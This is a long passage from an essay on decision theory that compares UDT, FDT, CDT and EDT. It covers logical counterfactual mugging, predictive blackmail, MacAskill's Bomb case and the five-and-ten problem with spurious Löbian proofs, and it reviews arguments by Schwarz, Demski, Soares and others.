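Wei Dai thinks the problem is harder when the uncertainty is mathematical. In logical counterfactual mugging, as the LessWrong Wiki describes it, Omega replaces the coin with the 10,000th digit of pi, counting odd as heads and even as tails. The agent doesn't know the digit beforehand, so she gives odd and even a probability of one-half each. Omega then tells her that the digit is even and asks for $100.

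The numbers are the same as before, so a policy of paying is again worth $4,950 by her earlier beliefs. But while the coin could have landed heads in some other possible world, there is no possible world in which an even digit of pi is odd. Dai remarks that not updating on a coin fits well with the idea that all possible worlds exist, but that extending this idea to impossible worlds seems to make no sense. His original version of UDT ignored observations when it ranked policies but did update on mathematical facts, so an agent who followed it and had worked out the digit would give "odd" a probability of zero and refuse to pay. He later tried to change this, but does not find his attempt very satisfying.

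The mathematical version also makes it hard to say what Omega is predicting. Martín Soto explains why in a 2023 draft, *Logically Updateless Decision-Making*, which a commenter quotes under *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*. With a coin, Omega can without contradiction run the agent's decision procedure on the observation "tails" and see what it returns. With a digit of pi, the agent might calculate the digit herself. If the digit is odd and Omega tells a simulated agent that it is even, she may notice the error and conclude that she is in a simulation.

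An agent could exploit this by checking the digit herself, refusing to pay if it is even, and paying if Omega says "even" but her own calculation says "odd". If the digit is even, she keeps her $100. If it is odd, the simulated agent notices the mistake and pays, so the real agent collects $10,000. She does as well as an agent who always pays when the digit is odd, and $100 better when it is even. To stop her, Omega would have to alter the simulated agent's calculation so that it also came out even. Soto points out that nobody has a principled way to decide which part of a computation works out the digit, and therefore which part to change.

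The post's author suggests treating the discovery of a mathematical fact like any other experience that could be mistaken. Someone who has calculated that the digit is even may have made an error, in which case it is odd and her willingness to pay could earn $10,000. This approach considers only possible worlds, but it requires a real chance of error. For paying to be worthwhile at these stakes, the chance that the digit is odd would have to be about 1% after she has checked it, and a careful person with a computer can make that chance much smaller. The commenter who quotes Soto adds that a procedure that relies on the agent thinking incorrectly is a poor model of what she would do if the digit were different.

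Another proposal uses logical inductors, algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, and improve those probabilities as they run. An agent could choose her policy using the probabilities from an early stage, when "odd" and "even" still looked equally likely, but she would have to decide how early that stage should be.

### Which earlier beliefs to use

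The same question arises with an ordinary coin. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* asks where the probability of one-half in the standard calculation comes from, since the agent had no opinion about this toss until Omega mentioned it. The calculation uses the beliefs she would hold after learning that Omega made the offer and tossed a fair coin, but before learning how it landed. UDT needs a justification for using her beliefs from exactly that point.

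Let h be the probability of heads in whichever earlier beliefs she uses. A policy of paying is worth:

$10,000 × h − $100 × (1 − h)

This is positive if h is above 1/101, or just under 1%, so an agent with h at one-half pays. Nesov's coin is deterministic, so an agent whose starting beliefs included enough physics and the exact state of Omega's hand could have given heads a probability near zero. She would refuse to pay, and she would also be following UDT.

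A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* raised a related problem by inventing No-mega, who is as honest and accurate as Omega. No-mega asks for nothing and gives $10,000 to people who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose that, before meeting either, a person has probability a of meeting Omega and probability b of meeting No-mega. Payers can then expect $4,950 × a and refusers $10,000 × b, so being a payer is better only if No-mega is less than about half as likely as Omega.

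Other commenters replied that No-mega no longer matters because the agent is talking to Omega. A UDT agent can't say this, because she isn't supposed to drop a possibility just because she has observed that it did not happen. If she drops No-mega for that reason, she should drop heads as well. One critic put this as a dilemma. If she uses her beliefs from before she met anybody, her answer depends on how likely she once thought various imaginary beings were. If she uses her present beliefs, she knows the coin landed tails, and paying only loses money. The best response is that she probably never had much reason to think No-mega more likely than someone who rewards payers, so the imaginary beings roughly cancel out and she can decide based on Omega's actual offer. That is plausible, but it makes her choice depend on an estimate she has no good way to check.

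An updateless agent still uses what she learns, since her earlier self would have wanted her to carry an umbrella on seeing rain. But her earlier probabilities may be bad. If she goes back too far, she relies on beliefs from before she knew much about the world, which may leave out ideas she had not yet thought of. If she doesn't go back far enough, her beliefs already include the result of the toss. Two updateless agents who start from different beliefs may also settle on policies that clash, and neither will revise hers merely because they meet. Wei Dai describes progress on these questions as significantly stalled.

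A person who builds a machine to make decisions for her has to choose its starting beliefs. Suppose she wants money for herself and knows that Omega's coin has already landed tails. She has good reason to build a machine that pays in every future mugging, since those coins could land in her favor. But she would rather keep the $100 for this toss, so she has the machine start out believing that this coin landed tails. The machine can then follow UDT without exception and still refuse to pay Omega for this toss.

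## Blackmail and Bomb: when the unlikely situation does occur

Some policies are useful because they make a bad situation rare. If an agent would never give in to blackmail, a blackmailer who can predict this has little reason to threaten her, so she rarely has to refuse. The main objection to choosing a policy for this reason is that the bad situation sometimes happens anyway, and following the policy then only hurts the agent.

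### Blackmail by someone who can predict the victim

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who has information that would cost both him and the agent $1,000,000 if it came out. He has written a program that will publish it unless she wires him $1,000 within 24 hours, and he can't stop the program once it is running. Because he doesn't want to incriminate himself, he runs it only if he predicts that she will pay. She then gets a letter saying that the program is running.

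CDT and EDT agents pay because they would rather lose $1,000 than $1,000,000. The blackmailer can foresee this, so he threatens them. An FDT agent considers what would happen under each possible output of her decision procedure on receiving the letter. If it returned "pay", he would blackmail her and she would lose $1,000, but if it returned "refuse", he would never run the program and she would lose nothing. She therefore refuses even after receiving the letter, as does a UDT agent.

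A CDT agent could ignore the letter about termites because paying would not have got rid of them, but here paying would stop the program. The refusal is more like the incumbent's threat of a price war. Both fail the test of subgame perfection because following through would hurt the agent that does it.

If the blackmailer is a perfect predictor, the FDT agent never actually has to refuse. But suppose he always threatens people who would pay, and also threatens a fraction e of those who would refuse, because he misjudges them. The average losses are:

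Pay: $1,000

Refuse: $1,000,000 × e

Refusing is the better policy if e is below 0.1%. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example e is 0.09%, so refusers lose $900 on average and an FDT agent refuses. At 0.11% they would lose $1,100 on average, and the agent would pay. (The paper gives the second figure as 0.011%, but this must be a slip, since the average loss at that rate would be only $110.) At 0.09%, nine refusers in every 10,000 get the letter, and each loses $1,000,000 to avoid paying $1,000.

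An FDT agent refuses only if the blackmailer's prediction depends on her decision procedure. William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, points out that a predictor can be accurate without modelling anyone's reasoning. If Scots tended to take one box in Newcomb's problem and the English tended to take two, a predictor could base its predictions on nationality, and an FDT agent facing that predictor would take both boxes. Similarly, she would pay a blackmailer who chose his victims by nationality, because refusing would not make him less likely to choose her.

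MacAskill counts this against FDT because people who favour one-boxing don't seem to care how the predictor works. There is also no sharp line between a rule of thumb and a model of the agent, so a tiny change in the predictor could reverse FDT's advice. Several defenders accept that the agent should take both boxes when the predictor goes by nationality. One adds that sudden switches are common in any decision, such as when one hotel's price slowly rises past another's. That explains the switch, but the agent still needs a way to tell whether a particular prediction depends on her procedure.

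### Refusing after the threat has come

*On Functional Decision Theory*, by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, calls FDT's advice about blackmail insane. Schwarz had reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it, he says, mainly because it was not clear or accurate enough. In his example, an agent has a secret that would ruin her if it came out, and paying a blackmailer $1 once would keep it quiet. The blackmailer is an extremely reliable but imperfect predictor. The agent is certain she will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing can't discourage anyone else from blackmailing her.

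An FDT agent refuses to pay the blackmailer $1, because people who refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz replies, "You are being blackmailed. Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." If the threatened ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, refusing is the better policy only if the blackmailer threatens fewer than one refuser in a million. Nearly all refusers would then never be blackmailed, but Schwarz is asking what the rare one who is blackmailed should do.

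One reader objected that a perfect predictor would make Schwarz's situation impossible, and that a fallible one would make it so unlikely that FDT agents still do better. Schwarz answered that he had meant a fallible predictor. He had already agreed that selfish FDT agents often do better on average, but he doesn't think this shows that refusing is rational. He admits that neither side can prove its view from neutral premises.

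Schwarz suggests another way to get the benefits of refusing. A very proud CDT agent might prefer ruin to giving in. She would refuse, and a blackmailer who knew this would leave her alone. If he threatened her anyway, refusing would still get her what she wanted most. An FDT agent who cares only about money and her reputation would lose both by refusing. Schwarz thinks evolution could have favoured feelings like pride instead of a different decision theory. This might explain why people admire someone who stands up to a blackmailer, though it gives a person without that pride no reason to refuse.

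### The bomb in the left box

In Bomb, MacAskill's best-known example, following the policy is as bad for the agent as possible. She must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated her to see which box she would take. He put a bomb in the left box if he predicted she would take the right one, and put nothing there if he predicted she would take the left one. He makes a mistake only once in a trillion trillion cases. He left a note saying that he predicted she would take the right box. She is the last person in the universe, so nobody will learn what she did or predict her again.

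MacAskill doesn't say what the simulated agent saw, which could change the prediction. Most people would go left if the left box was empty and right if it held a bomb. If the predictor only tries to predict the agent's actual choice, either prediction about such a person would come true, so the story doesn't determine whether she would find a bomb. If the simulated agent saw an empty left box, she would have gone left, so a real bomb would mean that the predictor had made a mistake. One commenter points out that a UDT agent would then go right, because her response to a bomb had no influence on the prediction.

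*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* fixes this in a version called Bomb*, where the predictor considers what she would do on seeing the bomb. Bomb* also replaces the $100 with a glitter bomb that takes hours to clean up. The table uses the Bomb* prediction rule but keeps the original $100, and it assumes that she goes left for free if the left box is empty.

| If she sees a bomb, she goes | Predictor is right | Predictor is wrong (once in 10²⁴) |
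|---|---|---|
| Left | No bomb, pays nothing | Bomb, burns to death |
| Right | Bomb, pays $100 | No bomb, pays nothing |

Suppose she would consider losing D dollars as bad as losing her life. A policy of going left costs D/10²⁴ dollars on average, and a policy of going right costs almost exactly $100. Left is therefore the better policy unless D is more than about 10²⁶. If she values her life at $10 million, going left costs her an average of 10⁻¹⁷ dollars.

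FDT and UDT agents go left. CDT and EDT agents can see the bomb and would rather pay $100 than die, so they go right. MacAskill appeals to a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, on which an agent who is certain what situation she is in and what each act would get her should choose the act with the highest payoff. He thinks any plausible decision theory must respect this principle, which FDT violates.

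One of MacAskill's commenters suspects that the extreme numbers distort people's judgement. Most people would not press a button that paid $100 and had a one in 10²⁴ chance of burning them to death, for reasons unrelated to decision theory. The commenter suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and making the predictor's errors more common. If the predictor is wrong 1% of the time, a policy of going left costs $10 on average, and a policy of going right costs $99. But an agent who sees the fine in the left box must still choose between losing $1,000 and losing $100. Choosing to lose $1,000 still seems odd, so the objection to FDT doesn't depend on the horror of burning to death.

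A real person would also have good reason to doubt the predictor's record. If she values her life at $10 million, going right is the better policy when there is more than a one in 100,000 chance that the story about the predictor is false and the bomb would be there whatever she was disposed to do. Nobody could be sure enough of such a strange story to rule that out, so in practice even an FDT agent should probably go right. MacAskill's agent has no such doubts because the problem statement excludes them.

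### Two ways to measure success

Each side can claim that its agents do better. The table shows what the agents lose on average and what they lose once they are in the bad situation.

| Response | Average loss over all cases | Loss once the threat or the bomb is there |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the blackmailer | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Refuse, with e at 0.09% | $900 | $1,000,000 |
| Go right | About $100 | $100 |
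| Go left | Almost nothing | Her life |

The middle column measures how well agents of a certain kind do across all cases. The last column shows which act is best for an agent who knows what has happened. Schwarz prefers to compare how well agents do in a wide range of decision problems, however those problems arose. He accepts that an engineer designing an agent should also consider which problems it is likely to face, but points out that the answer would depend on the environment, since someone might set out to punish FDT agents.

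Yudkowsky and Soares agree that no theory does best everywhere. They claim only that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends just on how the agent behaves in the problem at hand. They admit they have no exact definition of fairness. Schwarz replies that a causal decision theorist could call Newcomb's problem unfair, because the agent's payoff also depends on what is already in the box, which she can't control. The two sides disagree about what depends on her choice, and they would have to settle that before they could agree on which problems are fair.

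MacAskill complains that Yudkowsky and Soares switch between several measures of success, including an agent's utility over her lifetime and her average utility if she faced the same problem repeatedly. Abram Demski, who commented on a draft, proposed always using expected utility, calculated from the probabilities that define the problem, before the agent observes anything. MacAskill answered with the example of an agent who expected to prefer an avocado sandwich to a hummus one, but has now tasted both and prefers hummus. He argued that by her earlier probabilities she should choose avocado, which is absurd. Demski replied that his measure ranks policies, and the best policy by those same probabilities is to choose whichever sandwich she finds she likes more.

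Demski's reply gives "FDT does better" an exact meaning, at least in problems with one player. He thinks it is fair to count the cases where the agent finds no bomb, because the statement of Bomb includes the predictor's error rate. He also thinks a decision problem should come with an account of how agents get into it. But the agent in front of the boxes can compare them without such an account, since she knows what is in both. Demski says he mainly wants to show that there is a coherent sense in which going left is optimal, whether or not one agrees with it. He succeeds, but MacAskill can still deny that this sense is the one that matters when the agent chooses.

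Demski also argues that CDT and EDT agents who could choose a decision procedure for future problems would often choose FDT, while an FDT agent would keep FDT. This argument doesn't simply assume his measure, because CDT itself recommends the change. But as in counterfactual mugging, an agent who already sees the bad outcome has no reason to switch for the choice she now faces.

MacAskill can also accept that it pays to be an FDT agent. In his Global CDT, he evaluates characters separately from acts, so a person might be wise to become someone who refuses blackmail and still be irrational when she refuses. In 2026 the blogger Bentham's Bulldog renewed this criticism in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, arguing that defenders of FDT need a reason to reject the distinction between a beneficial disposition and a rational one. Parfit relied on the same distinction when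 he described the father who takes a drug to resist a robber. Demski replies that the best decision procedure should lead to the best policies, and the best policies to the best acts. That would be a tidier theory, but it isn't obvious that rationality has to be tidy in this way.

Schwarz also doubts that FDT agents always do better on average. He imagines a man deciding whether to have children, which the man knows would make him miserable. The man's father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT, so if FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist. He would rather exist miserably than not at all, so FDT recommends having children, and he is miserable. A CDT agent in his place would have none and be happy. The reader who had objected to the blackmail case replied that FDT makes it less likely that the man never exists. Which theory does better here depends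 on whether one counts people who were never born, so even the average over all cases can be unclear.

### Whether the bomb is really there

Some defenders say critics have misunderstood the situation. In *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021), the LessWrong contributor Heighn argues that going left is correct because people who would go left almost never see a bomb. Vladimir Nesov goes further in the comments, calling the scene almost entirely "a figment of predictor's imagination" if the agent would go left. He thinks the two sides misunderstand each other because most readers assume that the situation in a thought experiment is real. Nesov asks only how the agent's decision procedure would respond to a certain input, as with the hitchhiker who never reaches town. Another commenter, Said Achmiz, objects that the bomb is there by stipulation, and that an agent looking at it has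 to act on what she sees.

An agent who would go left can meet a real bomb, because MacAskill's predictor sometimes makes mistakes. About one in every 10²⁴ people who would go left finds a bomb and burns to death. Nesov's claim that this never happens would be right if the predictor were perfect. Heighn says the problem is contradictory, because it states that there is a bomb in the left box and also implies that there is no bomb if the agent goes left. With a fallible predictor, it implies only that there is almost certainly no bomb. Nesov accepts that the unlucky person could exist, but says he counts very improbable outcomes as impossible. This gives her almost no weight, as one would when averaging over all cases, so it doesn't give her a reason to go left.

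*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) defends FDT on the grounds that the agent and the predictor both compute the agent's decision procedure. This link explains why people who would go left rarely find a bomb. But if the predictor expected the agent to go right and she goes left, the link has failed in her case and can't save her.

One of MacAskill's commenters argues that if the predictor simulates the agent seeing the note, she should go left because she is almost certainly in the simulation. But how likely she is to be in the simulation depends on what she would do. Suppose the predictor simulates each person once, looking at a bomb. Someone who would go left almost never sees a bomb in reality, so if she sees one, she is almost certainly simulated. Someone who would go right sees a bomb once in the simulation and almost always again in reality,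 so the chance that she is real is about one-half.

A CDT agent who expects to go right will therefore think that going left has a 50% chance of killing her, and will go right. If she expects to go left, she will be almost sure that she is simulated and that going left will keep the bomb out of the real box, which gives her reason to go left if she cares about the real agent. Either way, she has reason to do what she already expected to do, so the possibility that she is a simulation doesn't help her decide between the two.

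She would also have to care about the real agent. A selfish agent might reason that if she is simulated, she will stop existing whichever box she takes, and if she is real, going left will kill her. She should therefore go right. Another commenter on MacAskill's critique points out that UDT can't accommodate this kind of selfishness, because it assigns utility to whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is the agent. The commenter thinks this is a problem for applying UDT to people, but not necessarily to machines, since their designers need not make them selfish. Bentham's Bulldog adds that we can stipulate that the simulation is not conscious, so a conscious agent would know she is real.

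### Bad luck and broken promises

Vaniver, another commenter, compares critics of going left to someone who calls plane crash victims morons for boarding the plane. Demski compares them to a gambler who took a bet at excellent odds and complains after losing. Both comparisons explain why going left is a good policy. But the passengers and the gambler can no longer change their decisions, whereas the agent who sees the bomb can still go right.

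Parfit's hitchhiker gives defenders a better argument. At the cash machine, the hitchhiker is already safe and knows that paying would cost her $1,000 and gain her nothing. Under Guaranteed Payoffs, she should not pay, so anyone who thinks she should has to reject or restrict the principle. Achmiz would pay the driver but go right in Bomb, because the driver saved the hitchhiker's life, while the agent who takes the bomb gets nothing in return. Heighn thinks this is inconsistent, since in both cases the agent acts too late to change the prediction.

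Achmiz's distinction is reasonable and matches the difference between the hitchhiker and counterfactual mugging. An agent who would go left usually benefits from her policy, because she saves $100, but not when she finds a bomb. Like someone who pays Omega after tails, she then makes a sacrifice in the one situation where her policy has done nothing for her. Someone can therefore reject Guaranteed Payoffs because of the hitchhiker and still go right.

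Another example from Bentham's Bulldog is closer to the hitchhiker than to Bomb. Everyone in the world is asleep, and a predictor who is 99.9% accurate will wake the agent only if he predicts that, thirty years later, she will cut off her own leg for no further benefit. An FDT agent who wakes up will eventually cut off her leg. Bentham's Bulldog finds this crazy, because by then she is already awake. But she has had thirty years of life because she is someone who would do it, so anyone who would pay the driver must explain why this case is different. Losing a leg is far worse than paying the driver and comes much later, which makes it harder to believe that a person would go through with it.

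In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, the agent who faces Bomb* made the post's general commitment long ago. She panics, cries and reaches for the right box, but can't bring herself to betray her past self, and goes left. The post doesn't claim that burning to death is the rational choice, so MacAskill could accept the story and still think she made a terrible mistake. An agent who sincerely resolves to go left, but would go right if she saw a bomb, gains nothing from her resolution. The predictor will almost certainly foresee this, so she will find a bomb in the left box, go right and spend a few hours cleaning up glitter.

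## The five-and-ten problem: reasoning about the option one will not take

In the blackmail and bomb cases, the agent faced someone who could predict her. An agent that can predict itself may run into trouble even when no one else is involved. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with the five-and-ten problem, in which a computer program can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. It should take the $10. But a program that chooses by proving what each option leads to can end up taking the $5, because it can prove that if it takes the $10, it gets $0.

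The difficulty arises because the program can reason about its own code. If the code leads it to take the $10, the program could, with enough time, prove that it doesn't take the $5. Yet to compare its options, it has to work out what would happen if it took the $5.

### How a valid proof leads to the wrong choice

Two short programs define the problem. The universe, U, pays out whatever the agent, A, takes. The agent has the code of both programs, including its own, and does the following:

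1. It spends a long time searching for a proof of some statement of the form "if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
2. If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5.
3. Otherwise it takes the $10.

In formal logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its first part is false. So if the agent takes the $5, "if A = 10 then U = 0" is true, and so is "if A = 10 then U = 1,000,000", even though the universe's code seems to support only x = 5 and y = 10.

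The other ingredient is Löb's theorem, from 1955. Suppose a formal system can prove that if it has a proof of some statement P, then P is true. By the theorem, the system can then prove P itself. Even a reliable system can therefore prove such a conditional only for statements it can prove anyway.

Now let P be the statement "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0". The agent can reason as follows:

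1. Suppose there is a proof of P.
2. The agent will find it, given enough time. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent will take the $5.
3. The universe will pay $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. "A = 10" is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
5. Therefore, if there is a proof of P, P is true.
6. By Löb's theorem, there is a proof of P.

The agent finds the proof and takes the $5. Its reasoning contains no mistake, since P is true of an agent that takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, because the agent rejects the $10 based on a claim that is true only because the agent rejects the $10. Searching longer doesn't help, since it only makes the agent more likely to find the proof.

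They admit that their agent is slightly rigged, because it takes the $10 only by default. A more even-handed agent would look for any proof of what both options lead to, then take the option that is better according to that proof. Its choice depends on which proof it finds first. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the $10 here, because the right answer follows almost immediately from the universe's code. But if the universe has to do a long calculation before paying out, a spurious proof can be the shortest, because it doesn't have to work through the calculation.

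People don't seem to have this problem. Someone who knows she will take the $10 may think she would have to be blind to take the $5. That prediction is odd but harmless, because it is about the worse option. The program's absurd prediction is about the better option, so the program rejects that option and never tests the prediction.

### Conditioning on the rejected option

An agent that uses probabilities instead of proofs can fail in a similar way. If an EDT agent is certain that it will take the $5, it can't condition on taking the $10, so it ignores that option and takes the $5. In standard probability theory every logical truth has probability 1, so any deterministic agent that knows its own code and situation starts out certain of its choice. The conditional probabilities that game theorists use for unreached moves would give the $10 option a value, but not necessarily the right one.

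The problem remains even if an agent is never completely certain what it will do, as when a program knows its code perfectly but is unsure of its hardware. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, imagine an agent that will almost certainly take the worse option, and will take the better one only if cosmic rays hit its circuits. Conditional on taking the better option, the agent is damaged. Suppose the options are $5 and $10, and the agent puts the cost of the damage at $8. It then values taking the $10 at $2 and taking the $5 at $5, so it takes the $5, however rare cosmic rays are. The conditional probability is well defined, but using it makes the agent treat the damage that would cause the choice as a consequence of the choice.

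Uncertainty about the problem doesn't prevent spurious proofs either. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still make the same mistake when it reasons about that case.

A CDT agent avoids this problem. In its causal graph, it sets its act to "take the $10" without changing its circuits, and finds that it would get $10. But the graph needs a single variable for the agent's act, and an exact description of a computer contains only transistors. Soares and Fallenstein object that nobody has said how to derive such a graph from such a description. They also think that CDT gives the wrong answer when the world contains copies of the agent, so they look for a logical alternative.

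### Acting against a proof of one's own choice

One repair makes the agent first look for a proof that it will not take some option. If it finds one, it takes that option immediately. Decision theorists call this "playing chicken with the universe."

The rule blocks the spurious proof. The universe's code implies that if A = 10 then U = 10, so a proof that if A = 10 then U = 0 would also give a proof that A is not 10. But an agent that found a proof that A is not 10 would take the $10. The system could verify this, so it would have proved a contradiction. As long as the system is consistent and the first search is thorough enough, no such proof exists, and the agent takes the $10.

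Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of UDT that gets similar protection from the order of its search. It searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express claims about programs. It first looks for an option that provably leads to the best outcome, then for one that provably leads to the second-best, and so on. In the five-and-ten problem, it starts by looking for an option that provably yields $10. It can't find a proof that taking the $5 yields $10, because if it did, it would take the $5 and the proof's conclusion would be false. It does find a proof that taking the $10 yields $10, so it takes the $10.

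This works because an agent that acts on a spurious proof of a good outcome refutes it, while one that acts on a spurious proof of a bad outcome avoids the option and so never refutes it. Soares and Fallenstein credit Tsvi Benson-Tilsen with the general theorem that, if PA is consistent, this agent gets the best outcome that it can prove any of its options leads to. But the agent is an idealization. It needs to know whether a proof exists, which no computer can always determine, and it can't handle outcomes that depend on chance.

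The same search can also give wrong answers about other programs. Suppose High, Medium and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1, and we use the search to find the best output for a program that always outputs Low. PA proves that the program doesn't output Medium, so it also proves that if the program outputs Medium, it gets 3. If the search tries Medium before High, it recommends Medium. Soares and Fallenstein wonder whether it makes sense to ask what would be best for such a program, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it is an agent.

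### Exploring and forgetting

An agent could also learn what its options lead to by trying each one at random with some small probability, which is called epsilon-exploration. It would sometimes take the $10, get $10 and correct its mistake. Demski and Garrabrant add that the agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. If it could, it might treat exploration as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. They suggest a rule that resembles playing chicken, in which an agent that is too sure of its choice makes a different one.

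Exploration teaches the agent what happens when it does something unpredictably, which may differ from what happens when it does the same thing regularly. In one example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer is an excellent judge of character. If the agent steals only as a rare random experiment, the interviewer may not foresee it, or may not mind a single theft, so the agent learns that stealing is worthwhile. If it then decides to steal regularly, the interviewer can tell and won't hire it. An agent that learned about Newcomb's problem from random choices the predictor couldn't foresee would likewise learn to take both boxes. Exploration can also be dangerous. To learn about traffic this way, a pedestrian would occasionally have to step in front of a car.

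Leong's approach in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* avoids experiments. For the transparent boxes, he erased the agent's decision and what she saw. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent forgets everything about itself except that it takes the $5 with some probability p and the $10 otherwise. Its expected payoff is:

$5 × p + $10 × (1 − p) = $10 − $5p

This is highest when p is zero, so it takes the $10. Every value of p describes a possible agent, so no contradiction arises. Leong says the agent loses nothing by forgetting that it maximizes utility, and he sees playing chicken as a trick for acting as if it had forgotten.

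Forgetting handles this problem well because the payoff depends only on which note the agent takes. The security guard's case is harder because if he forgets whether he steals, he must also forget what the interviewer thinks of him, which requires knowing that her opinion depends on his choice. Leong would replace the agent's decision procedure with one that chooses differently, and make the same replacement in everything linked to it. The new procedure has to be similar to the old one, but he does not specify how. He describes his scheme as informal and hopes that someone will formalize it.

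### A short proof can still mislead

If both "A = 10 leads to 10" and "A = 10 leads to 0" have proofs, perhaps the agent should trust the one with the shorter proof. Scott Garrabrant informally conjectured that if it is easy to prove that φ implies ψ, and much harder or impossible to prove that φ implies the opposite, then ψ really would have followed from φ.

*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes an agent with two options. Option 2 always pays 5. Option 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes option 1 if PA proves that option 1 would pay 10, and otherwise it takes option 2. Nearly every mathematician believes that PA is consistent, so one would expect option 1 to pay 10. But PA proves that if the agent takes option 1, it gets 0. In a slightly shortened form, the argument runs:

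1. Suppose the agent takes option 1 and doesn't get 0. Then PA is consistent.
2. The agent takes option 1 only if PA proves that option 1 would pay 10, so PA proves this.
3. PA can check that the agent's search succeeded, so PA also proves that the agent takes option 1.
4. PA therefore proves that the agent gets 10, and so that PA is consistent.
5. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. This contradicts step 1.

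PA can't prove the opposite claim, that taking option 1 would pay something other than 0, because it can't rule out its own inconsistency. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so the agent's search would succeed and the agent would take option 1 and get 0. The conjecture therefore implies that if the agent had taken option 1, it would have received nothing and PA would have been inconsistent.

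The post also gives a version in which both claims have proofs, but the agent considers only proofs up to a certain length. The misleading proof is short, and doubling the limit adds only a roughly fixed amount to its length. PA can also prove that option 1 would pay 10, by tracing the agent's computation to its choice of option 2. But that proof must be longer than the limit, since otherwise the agent would have found it and taken option 1.

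These results about PA are theorems, whereas the claim that option 1 would really have yielded 10 rests on intuition. The post supports that claim by identifying where the reasoning goes wrong. Step 2 goes backwards from an effect (the agent's act) to its cause (a successful search). Pearl's method would cut that link before supposing a different act, but nobody has found a good equivalent for logical facts.

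Playing chicken, where the agent first takes any option that PA proves it won't take, doesn't solve this problem. Suppose PA proves that option 1 would pay 0. The agent might take option 1 because PA proved that it wouldn't, in which case PA is inconsistent and the agent gets 0. Or it might take option 1 because PA proved that the option would pay 10. But PA would then have proved that option 1 pays both 0 and 10, and therefore that the agent doesn't take it, so the first case applies. So if PA proves that option 1 would pay 0, then it would pay 0, and by Löb's theorem PA does prove this. The agent takes option 2 and gets 5.

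### Why FDT needs logical counterfactuals

An FDT agent faces this problem in every decision because it supposes that its decision procedure returns something other than what it actually returns. Yudkowsky and Soares would like an operation that takes any logical statement and gives the probabilities that would hold if it were true. For example, it would give the probability of the Riemann hypothesis if the twin prime conjecture were false. They say it isn't clear how to define such an operation, so they rely on a graph of logical dependence instead.

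They consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. An FDT agent also needs to answer only a narrow range of questions, such as how a predictor would respond to a different output. People can do this fairly well without a theory. They sometimes notice that others are predicting them and take that into account.

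The comparison with mathematicians works for an agent that is still deciding, because nobody has proved or refuted the twin prime conjecture. But the program in the five-and-ten problem can refute one of its options before it chooses. Soares and Fallenstein give a better example in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*. If P = NP, computers could quickly solve any problem whose solutions they can quickly check, and much of the cryptography that protects the internet would fail. It seems that we could still say this after somebody had proved that P is not equal to NP. This suggests that some logical counterfactuals remain meaningful after a refutation, though it doesn't show how to evaluate them.

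Schwarz draws the opposite lesson from mathematics. To show that there is no largest prime, a mathematician supposes that there is one and derives a contradiction. She accepts whatever follows from the supposition, however absurd. If FDT agents reasoned like this, they would conclude that if FDT recommended two boxes, the second box would be empty, would contain a million dollars, and would contain a round square.

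He has two further worries. The first is that an agent that supposes a mathematical falsehood presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic, which implies that the supposition is false, so the agent's probabilities are no longer coherent. The second is that it is unclear whether FDT would still recommend the same things in other problems if it recommended something different in one. If it would not, an FDT agent might choose an act because of what a different act would gain in some other problem.

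### Supposing that one is a different kind of agent

Schwarz asks why FDT agents have to suppose a mathematical falsehood. They could suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem." This is an ordinary supposition, because some possible agents do choose A, even if they don't follow FDT. In the five-and-ten problem, a program that is going to take the $5 can suppose without contradiction that it is the kind that takes the $10. To do this, it must stop treating its own code as fixed, much as in Leong's forgetting. Schwarz notes that Yudkowsky and Soares hold fixed the agent's certainty that it follows FDT, and says they don't explain why.

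They discuss a similar proposal, in which the agent asks what would happen if it used a different decision procedure, and then does what the best one would do. They object that the predictor in Newcomb's problem predicts the behavior of the agent's actual procedure. To keep the prediction consistent with the act, the agent would have to imagine that everyone who predicts its actual procedure expects it to behave like the alternative procedure, which is again a logical counterfactual.

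Whether the objection succeeds depends on how the predictor works. If she examined the agent, a different kind of agent would have caused her to predict differently, so Schwarz's supposition is enough. But suppose two programmers who have never met happen to write the same program, and the two copies play a prisoner's dilemma. If one copy had been a different kind of agent, the other would not have changed. An agent that supposes only a change in its own kind would therefore defect. Yudkowsky and Soares want it to cooperate, which requires the logical supposition. Schwarz can accept defection, because he thinks selfish agents should defect against their twins.

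### Conditioning or intervening on a logical fact

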